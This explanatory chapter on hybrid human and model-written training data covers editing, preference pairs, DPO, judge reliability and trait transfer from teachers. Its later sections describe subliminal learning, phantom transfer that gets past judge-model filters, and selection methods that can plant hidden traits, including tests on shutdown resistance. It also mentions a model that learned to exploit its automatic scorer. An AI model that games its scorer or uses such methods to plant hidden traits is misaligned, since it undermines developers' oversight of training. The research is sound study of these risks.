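An edit adds more to the usual loss than its length suggests. Suppose an editor replaces 10 of the 200 tokens in the email to the landlord, leaving 95% of the response as the teacher wrote it. If the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.9 and each of the editor's a probability of 0.01, the teacher's 190 tokens add about 20 to the loss and the editor's 10 add about 46.

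The student model still learns from the parts of a response that an editor leaves unchanged. If the editor corrects a date and softens a phrase, the student still learns the teacher model's length, order of points and choice of what to leave out. An editor reading a fluent draft may not notice that it omits a warning or reframes the question. A full rewrite can change these things, as the final rewriting step did in Anthropic's difficult advice data.

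The best record of what editors do is *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Seventeen language experts examined 6,000 examples from Alpaca and set aside 1,088 as unsuitable, for example because the task referred to a missing photo. They found faults in 2,301 of the rest (46.8%) and revised them, which took 129 working days in total. They changed the instruction in 1,079 of these, mostly to correct language and layout.

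| Main change to the response | Share |
|---|---|
| Adding points, explanation or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewriting for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% |
| Adjusting layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Correcting facts, sums or common-sense errors | 6.7% |
| Other, including safety | 1.9% |

Most of the editing made responses fuller or easier to read. Only a small share of the edits mainly corrected errors, perhaps because the experts were linguists and had set aside the most specialised examples.

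Liu and colleagues put the 2,301 revised examples back into the 52,000-example dataset and trained LLaMA 7B on the result. They also trained a model, CoachLM, on the most heavily revised 30% to imitate the editors, and used it to revise nearly the whole dataset. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by PandaLM, a small open model, with ties counting as half a win.

| Test | Original Alpaca | With 2,301 human revisions | Revised by CoachLM |
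|---|---|---|---|
| CoachLM150 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| PandaLM170 | 62.6% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna80 | 38.8% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-Instruct252 | 53.8% | 55.0% | 76.0% |

The human revisions changed about 4% of the data and added 1.2 to 4.0 points. CoachLM gained much more because it revised almost everything. But it also more than tripled the average response length, from 44 to 143 words, so a judge's preference for longer responses may explain part of the gain.

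Replacing the original examples with lightly edited versions steadily improved the student, but including light edits in CoachLM's training made it a worse editor. CoachLM could also make errors worse. One evaluator described a response with an invented fact, which CoachLM expanded on as if it were true.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see today, because the drafts came from a 2022 model and the student was a 7B model from early 2023. *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024) had people edit machine-written Italian dialogues and trained three sizes of one model on the edited and unedited versions. Readers rated the edited dialogues higher, and models trained on them did better overall, but the benefit was smaller for larger models. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) applied experts' edits to drafts gradually and used a model to rate the writing quality. The scores also rose gradually,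 so even partial editing seems to help. However, the rating model was built on such edits, and its scores don't show what a student would learn from the text.

*CoachLM* and *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* compare edited drafts with unedited ones, so neither shows whether editing a draft produces better training data than writing from scratch. *Beemo* (2024) has the data to test this. It takes prompts and responses from No Robots, a dataset written entirely by people, and adds a model's response to each prompt, an expert's edit of that response and other models' edits of it. Training a separate student model on each version would answer the question fairly directly.

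Responses written from scratch may not be better than edited model drafts. An edited draft is closer to a model's own text, so it might disturb an existing assistant less than Dolly's human-written responses did. But a response written from scratch is more likely to avoid the teacher model's framing of the problem.

### Where people's time goes furthest

Editing every response in a large dataset is impractical. Huawei's annotators each cleaned about 80 examples a day, and nearly 100 when CoachLM revised the drafts first. Liu and colleagues credit CoachLM with a 15–20% gain and attribute the rest of the increase to practice. At 100 examples a day, one person would need about 4,500 working days to work through Ma and colleagues' 453,889 instructions.

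NADA suggests that experts are better used to find the questions that models answer badly and decide what a good answer looks like. Its experts worked on fewer than 3,000 examples, which visibly changed a model trained on nearly three million. The random editing that Liu and colleagues tested covered a similar number of examples, but much of the effort went into making acceptable responses fuller. The two experiments used different models, tests and judges, so their results don't show how much more effective one approach is than the other.

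Reflection AI had people spend their time judging responses instead of writing. Every two weeks, it collected new ratings of responses that its latest models and comparable outside models gave to 200 to 300 prompts. Five people compared each pair of responses and rated qualities such as correctness, tone and focus. The company used these ratings to adjust its judge models, which scored far more responses than people could read.

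The ratings had to be fresh because raters' priorities changed as the model improved. At first they cared most about whether a response covered the whole request, and later they cared more about whether it stayed on point. In an early run, the model learned to exploit its automatic scorer, and its score on separate test prompts rose and then collapsed. By the end, the adjusted judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge matched these raters on average, though it is weak evidence about rare or morally difficult requests.

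When a dataset is meant to convey particular values, it makes sense to start by searching for bad answers, as NADA's experts did. An expert can edit a draft whose facts and framing are sound, but should rewrite it from scratch if the framing is wrong, because correcting individual sentences will leave the teacher model's framing in place. If a model later changes the style of these examples or translates them, a person should check them again, since a small change of wording can make a contested opinion look settled.

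## Making preference pairs from the same instructions

People can usually compare two responses faster than they can write one, and preference pairs turn such comparisons into training data. Models write the responses to each human instruction, and a person or another model picks the better one.

Unlike imitation, this method doesn't require the judge to write anything. A choice between two drafts of the landlord email carries at most one bit of information. The judge can pick the warmer draft but can't add a repair deadline that both drafts lack.

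### The DPO loss and one worked pair

Developers can train a reward model to score the better response higher, then use reinforcement learning to make the student write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler, because it trains the student on the pairs themselves. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe both methods. The DPO loss for one pair is

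L = −log σ( β · [ (log p(chosen) − log p_ref(chosen)) − (log p(rejected) − log p_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to a whole response, given the instruction, and p_ref is the same probability under a copy of the student frozen before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given change from p_ref to p counts.

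Suppose a judge prefers a short email to the landlord over a rambling one. These log-probabilities are invented:

| | Chosen email | Rejected email |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | −140 | −130 |
| Student after some training | −138 | −133 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

Before training, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. After some training, the difference between the changes is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. The loss has fallen even though the student still gives the rambling email a higher probability than the short one, because the loss depends on how much each probability has changed, not on which is higher.

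The loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen email had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 7. DPO can therefore make the preferred response less likely, as long as the other response falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged.

### A model or a person as the judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the judge. The chip company Nvidia has used human judges. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its collections, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one. Both collections take most or all of their instructions from real users, through WildChat or ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations.

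| Collection | Size | Responses to each instruction | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 instructions | four, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 instructions | two, from models and some human writers | at least three people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | two, from a pool of 17 models | three to five people |

People wrote only some of UltraFeedback's instructions. About 20,000 come from ShareGPT, another 20,000 from two model-generated collections, and most of the rest from Flan's reworded language tasks. For each instruction, a program picked four models at random and gave each a principle to follow, so that the responses would differ more. The pool of models included several sizes of the same model, so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise, a model trained on the data might learn to copy that style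 instead of whatever made the responses better.

GPT-4 read all four responses together, explained its ratings, and scored each response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 comparisons. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes rated its own responses.

To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. GPT-4 was less reliable on reasoning tasks, where an expert's check of the correct answers matched the students' verdicts more closely than GPT-4's.

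### What careful human judging involves

Nvidia's first collection, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 people, with one person rating each response. For HelpSteer2, the company engaged about 1,000 people, and an average of 3.41 of them rated each sample. Their agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters raised it to 0.706, and dropping the remaining large disagreements raised it to 0.791. Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings.

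HelpSteer3-Preference involved more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Each person rated one of the two responses "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but couldn't use language models.

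Agreement reached 0.89, but this figure is inflated because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair. They dropped the pair if even those differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. That makes sense for factual questions, but for moral questions it tends to remove the cases on which people really disagree. The developers also filtered out potentially unsafe conversations, so the pairs offer little guidance on refusals.

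Human judging is also far more expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's judgements for Tulu 3's preference data cost about $10,000 for 271,000 instructions, or under 4 cents each. A HelpSteer3 judge had to read about 6,000 characters per pair, roughly 1,000 words. If that took five minutes at $15 an hour, three judgements per pair would cost $3.75, about a hundred times GPT-4o's cost per instruction. Judging the whole HelpSteer3 collection would cost around $150,000, not counting discarded ratings or higher pay for specialists.

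It is harder to establish whether spending the extra money produces a better student model. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70B Llama model as a reward model on several datasets, then measured how often it scored a better response above a worse one on two tests, both mainly about correctness.

| Training data | Judges | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | people | 79.9% | 73.7% |
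| HelpSteer3, all parts | people | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | people | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | people and models | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork | people and models | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The collections judged only by people did best, but they also differ from the others in their instructions and responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using human judges. The full HelpSteer3 barely beat HelpSteer2-Preference, which is less than a quarter of its size.

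A reward model's test score is also a poor guide to how well the student it trains will perform. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's multilingual part had the best RM-Bench score of its type, 82.4%. When Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, the student's Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 69.8. With the English reward model, it rose to 87.0. But the English reward model was much more easily swayed by length, preferring a short correct response to a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the multilingual one. Since a model also judges Arena-Hard, some of the larger gain may be due to both models favoring longer answers.

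### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A mixed approach has a model judge everything and asks people to check only the pairs it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by

gap = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

where r is the reward model's score. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels. A negative gap means that the reward model disagrees with the label even after training on it. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically, and people check the next most doubtful ones. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, together with the pairs whose labels seem safe. After a few rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole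 dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations, and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. They trained students with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with those the model gave before DPO. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
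| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the two mixed versions, people labelled only 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the TL;DR pairs. Targeting the doubtful pairs clearly helped on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4o's labels alone brought no improvement. The lead over purely human labels is only about two points and could be noise, although Xu and colleagues suggest that their method also filters out the human judges' mistakes.

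A reward model trained on the relabelled HH-RLHF data predicted people's choices on 91.8% of unseen pairs, while Cui and colleagues' best reward model reached 71.0% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The human labels in this experiment may therefore have been unusually consistent, which would make mistakes easier to find than in ordinary data.

This kind of routing can also miss a bias that is part of the judge model's usual pattern, because it finds labels that conflict with that pattern. If GPT-4o always favoured cautious advice, the reward model would learn to do the same, the gaps would be large and positive, and people would review few of those pairs. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the confident labels, under 0.1% of the data. A developer who cares about particular values should check more of these labels, chosen by topic.

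### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng and colleagues show that the chosen response doesn't have to be better than what the student already writes. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that a student can improve from two responses that are no better than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

Their simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model writes. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as imitation would suggest. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings and went far past the number in either example. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal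 numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

Geng and colleagues then used the idea to replace the expensive part of Tulu 3's preference data. They kept the instructions but had one small model write all the chosen responses and an even smaller one from the same family write all the rejected ones. Nobody judged the individual pairs. They trained Tulu 3's 8B model, after SFT, on these pairs, and the scores are averages over 11 tests.

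| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's own, with GPT-4o as judge | | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models matched Tulu 3's data while using about 6% of the computing to generate responses and no paid judge. When GPT-4o judged these pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its choices gave a similar score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented model, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

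Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. A classifier's accuracy depends on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Write a_c, a_r and a_s for the cosines of that angle for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and the useful part of that push is

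(a_c − a_r) · (1 − a_s²)

This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student beats both. For teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy and a student with 80%, the cosines are 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, and the useful part is about 0.10. The teachers' mistakes also push the student in wrong directions, but with many parameters, randomly chosen teachers rarely share the student's mistakes. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve this student. Real language models train on similar text and probably share mistakes, so the proof shows how delta learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

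Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, students improved more as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then the gains levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training, as in the second version of the landlord example. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

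A student can also learn a difference that the developer didn't intend. The best Qwen pair lowered the student's average score on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, mostly because jailbreaks worked more often. Tulu 3's data also lowered it, to 87.3, so the instructions may be part of the cause. But Qwen2.5-3B, the model treated as better, is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so it was the worse example of resisting jailbreaks. Model size is a simple substitute for a judge of general ability, but it shouldn't be used to choose the response with better values.

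### When both responses share the same values

Preference training can move a student beyond both responses in a pair, but only in the ways the two differ. Suppose both drafts to the landlord apologise for the trouble because both teachers tend to apologise. The apology then appears on both sides of the DPO loss and largely cancels out, so the student gets no consistent signal to apologise less, whichever draft the judge picks. This limits ordinary preference data, because the two responses in a standard pair usually differ much more in style than in values, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

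A developer can use more varied teachers, as UltraFeedback does by mixing model families and giving them different principles. This takes little effort, but different models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so using more of them may add little variety on a moral question.

People can also write one of the responses in a pair. Human writers supplied 5.9% of the responses in HelpSteer2. For NADA, Sencar and colleagues paired the experts' approved answers with model responses marked unacceptable, though these pairs brought no clear gain beyond SFT. Human writing can introduce a position that no available model produces, but it also differs from model writing in length, vocabulary and layout, and DPO may teach the student those differences too.

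The most direct remedy is to have one model write both responses so that they differ on the chosen point. Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response supporting a position and one opposing it for value-laden prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, yielding 9,453 prompts with paired responses. They then trained one set of student models to prefer the supporting responses and another to prefer the opposing ones.

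With these pairs, DPO clearly changed the students' positions. On immigration, Llama-3-3B's average probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.53 when the chosen responses were supportive. When they were opposed, the model moved only partway towards opposition, because it had rarely taken that stance after SFT. SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen copy, raised support by only 0.15, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises moving away from the starting model, hardly changed it.

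The same approach could work with a developer's written principles. The teacher would answer each human instruction once with a principle in its prompt and once with a contrary one, and people would check which answer fits the principle better. Before training, it's worth reading a couple of hundred pairs and counting how many differ on the intended point. If few do, the developer needs different responses, because a better judge won't help.

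## What the student takes over from the teacher

Developers choose a teacher for the quality of its answers, but the student trains on everything in those answers, so it also picks up the teacher's formatting, many of its opinions and sometimes traits that no reader could find in the text.

### Layout and wording

Layout is the easiest of these to measure. Feuer and Hegde trained two Llama-3.1-8B students, each on 500,000 conversations from a different teacher. To compare the students with their teachers, they counted the formatting in each model's answers to 80 MT-Bench questions.

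| Element | Qwen2.5-72B | Its student | Llama-3.3-70B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 741 | 808 | 406 | 331 |
| Bulleted lists | 230 | 260 | 116 | 109 |
| Numbered lists | 83 | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| Second-level headings | 0 | 0 | 38 | 13 |
| Third-level headings | 135 | 149 | 22 | 32 |

On average across ten measures, the Qwen-taught student's count was 1.05 times its teacher's, and the Llama-taught student's was 0.91 times its teacher's. The Qwen-taught student's count was on average 2.61 times the Llama-taught student's, but this falls to about 1.7 without fourth-level headings, a rare element that the Qwen-taught student used 33 times and the Llama-taught student used 3 times. Both students started from the same base model and trained on the same instructions, so the twofold difference in bold text and bullets must come from the teachers.

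Accuracy carried over less well. A judge model preferred the Qwen-taught student's answer on 40% of turns and the Llama-taught student's on 22.5%, although their answers differed in length by only 6%. On five turns, the Qwen-taught student beat the Llama-taught student but lost to the Llama teacher. On four of these, the judge cited factual problems in the Llama-taught student's answer. This sample is very small, but it fits the earlier finding that students don't reliably acquire a teacher's benchmark skills.

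Feuer and Hegde conclude from a comparison of wording that different models' responses are unusually similar. They compared 500 responses from about 25 models with other models' responses using ROUGE-1, a score for shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The models averaged between 0.19 and 0.37, and larger models tended to score higher. Feuer and Hegde had no human answers to the same instructions, so they argue from older research in which people summarising the same article chose quite different content. ROUGE-1 also counts words such as "the", which any two English texts share. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that models resemble each other more than people do, though this is plausible.

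### Opinions

Two answers can share most of their words and still take opposite sides, so measuring opinions requires a different test. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They removed factual questions, such as those about the current rate of immigration, and kept 550 questions on which people disagree, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

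The researchers saved copies of each model throughout training and had every copy answer each question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels, so a change of 0.10 means the average probability of a stance moved by ten percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

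Bhatia and colleagues trained base models of Llama 3 and Qwen3, in two sizes each, on either WildChat, with its original ChatGPT responses, or Alpaca. With WildChat, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration rose by 0.38, coming within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the neutral share changed by only 0.01, while the supportive share rose by 0.15. Other topics and models showed the same pattern.

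The datasets show the same pattern. Bhatia and colleagues searched each one for examples similar to their questions and classified them. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. They attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote most of its responses and tended to decline to take sides. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were closer to refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. A student that seems even-handed after such training may often be avoiding the question.

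This explanation is probably right about GPT-3.5, but the experiment doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. Users wrote WildChat's instructions, while a model generated Alpaca's. The instructions matter because a request for the benefits of a policy will get a supportive answer from almost any teacher. WildChat's training set was also more than five times as large. A better test of the teacher's effect would train students on the same instructions with responses from different teachers, and Feuer and Hegde's 54 sets of WildChat responses would make that easy.

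Later preference training mostly left these opinions in place. Bhatia and colleagues trained the students further on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with three methods. On immigration, UltraFeedback lowered the neutral share by 0.10 to 0.17. They call such changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. The two responses in most pairs hardly differ in values. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which similarly reports that SFT mostly determines the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

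### Traits that the data never mentions

A student can also acquire a trait from responses that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
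3. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on the lists with the ordinary SFT loss. It never sees the system prompt.

When someone then asks the student for its favourite animal, it often names owls.

Developers use the same procedure, context distillation, to teach written principles. The principles visibly change the responses, while these lists look random.

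### How numbers can carry a preference

The best-supported explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model reads text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed one for each trait:

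v = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

On this account, telling the teacher to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding a vector v to its activations. This makes the word "owl" more likely in a conversation about animals and, as a side effect, makes some numbers slightly more likely in a list. The student lowers its loss by matching this shift in which numbers appear. Because the student is the same model as the teacher, it can do this effectively by learning to add something close to v, which also changes what it writes about animals.

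When Blank and colleagues removed the vector v from the teacher's activations but left the system prompt in place, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added v without the system prompt, the students did acquire the trait. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed over half of the effect, so v explains most of the effect in the student but perhaps not all. Across 16 animals, the traits that passed to students were mostly the ones that v could produce directly (the correlation was 0.75).

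This would also explain why the teacher and student need to start from the same model. Another model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't move it towards owls. When the researchers steered OLMo, a model from a different developer, along its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. A shared starting model may not always be necessary, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

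Two earlier explanations concern the numbers themselves. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still passes to the student when training leaves out the entangled tokens. They traced the effect to a few positions in each list where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers, and ignoring those positions in training removed most of it. Their result is compatible with the steering vector, which describes what the student learns from the signal at those positions.

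Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several explanations of how students pick up a teacher's traits in 12 settings. Steering a model with the teacher's vector predicted fairly well which traits students would gain, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. Measures based on entangled tokens did much worse, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44.

The student often acquires a vaguer preference than the teacher's. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the one in the teacher's system prompt.

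Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate something. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher said cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The results for the colour crimson did depend on whether the teacher loved or hated it: 65% of answers named it as a favourite after a teacher that loved it, and 3% after one that hated it. A developer who tells a teacher to avoid a subject may therefore make the student more likely to bring it up.

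### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model's parameters. For a matrix of parameters W, the new matrix is

W + (α/r) · B · A

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their width, and α scales the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

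In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. With 10,000 number lists per teacher, it was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable way to pass on traits.

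Feng and colleagues disputed this in November. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, and when the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Those two figures alone would support Nief's title, but Feng and colleagues also produced the effect in other ways. With a penalty on large parameter changes, a rank-256 student acquired the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty. More data also strengthened the effect, provided the examples were new. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 LoRA to produce the effect. They conclude that the effect grows with regularization, which is anything that restricts how freely training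 can fit the data, and that LoRA is only one form of it.

Feng's account is more convincing because it explains both the LoRA results and the others. The percentages are close to a worst case, though, since the researchers reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest effect at each rank. These results give little reason for concern to a developer who fully fine-tunes on ten thousand examples. Developers who use hybrid datasets have more reason for concern, because these datasets often hold hundreds of thousands of different examples and many developers use LoRA to save money.

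### What filtering can remove

The obvious defence is to delete whatever carries the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this with two models, 16 traits and six formats, such as numbers, punctuation and code, that contain no ordinary words. In each round, they banned the character that a teacher with the trait overused most at a given position, then generated new responses.

A teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When that was banned, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it overused 8 as the third digit. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, banning one overused character led the teacher to overuse another. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral system prompts. When all digits were banned, a teacher told to love snails sometimes wrote "Snail" in its lists, and misspellings of it when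 the name was banned too.

Kim and Choi stress that banning characters moves the trait elsewhere in the teacher's output, but their test on students is more encouraging. The widest ban left the outputs of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before, yet it cut the trait that students acquired to a quarter. Much of the remaining difference evidently has no effect on the student. Intervening in the small set of internal components that write the trait into the teacher's output only halved the effect, and it requires access to the teacher's internals, which a commercial service doesn't give. But character bans have no obvious equivalent in ordinary prose, because a teacher can't write an email without common words.

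### How far this applies to chat data

Lists of numbers are an extreme case, but researchers have also passed traits through code, paraphrases and solutions to maths problems. The closest test to a hybrid dataset is phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a system prompt instructs the teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and the teacher answers ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Rules and a judge model then remove every answer that refers to the favoured subject. The judge is given the subject and instructed to flag even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference.

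Phantom transfer can also work between different base models, which suggests that it is partly something other than subliminal learning. Follow-up studies by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues found that the filtered answers still contain faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models can often identify, and Feng's results are consistent with this. The filter therefore probably misses some evidence in chat data, and better filters might catch more of it, whereas number lists contain no evidence that a reader could detect.

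Selecting examples can have the same effect as writing them. Logit-linear selection, another 2026 method, takes existing preference pairs and scores each one by

w = [log p(chosen | s, x) − log p(rejected | s, x)] − [log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x)]

where x is the instruction, s is a system prompt describing the trait, and p is the teacher's probability. If the trait prompt widens the gap between the two responses from 4 to 6, the pair scores 2. Training a student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the trait. Feng and colleagues got this to work on pairs from SHP, a collection of human-written replies from Reddit. The hidden preference there came from a model's choice of examples, even though people wrote the words. A judge model with a consistent bias might do the same by accident when it filters a dataset.

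So far, the evidence on chat data is mostly about simple preferences. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested phantom transfer and logit-linear selection on eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Both methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours.

### Misalignment from model-written text

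Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning datasets known to cause this all contain model-written text. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues asked whether human-written text could also cause it, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

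They first looked for internal features that become more active in misaligned models. Several correspond to villainous or manipulative characters, and artificially strengthening one of them made up to 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated such features most. The results included blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional villains. From these they built three kinds of training data:

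- The raw page as the response to a generic request, "Tell me about this".
- The page with web clutter removed but its content and tone preserved, paired with a model-written instruction that it might answer.
- A new instruction and response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using the page only as a source of ideas.

A repeat of the experiment used randomly drawn pages to control for content. Each trained model answered each of eight open questions 30 times, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The table shows two models, each trained on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

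| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected human pages, cleaned | 2.3% misaligned, 73% incoherent | 4.6% misaligned, 32% incoherent |
| Model-written pairs from selected pages | 6.3% misaligned, 16% incoherent | 10.4% misaligned, 10% incoherent |
| Model-written pairs from random pages | 3.8% misaligned | 4.0% misaligned |

The raw pages worked even less well than the cleaned ones, and models trained on them often answered in text resembling a web page. Model-written pairs based on pages selected for Gemma 3 also misaligned Gemma 2. The random pages show that subject matter explains much of the effect. But 4% is well above the 0.4% or less that Vetter and colleagues found after training on good advice, so something in the generated pairs besides the selected content seems to contribute.

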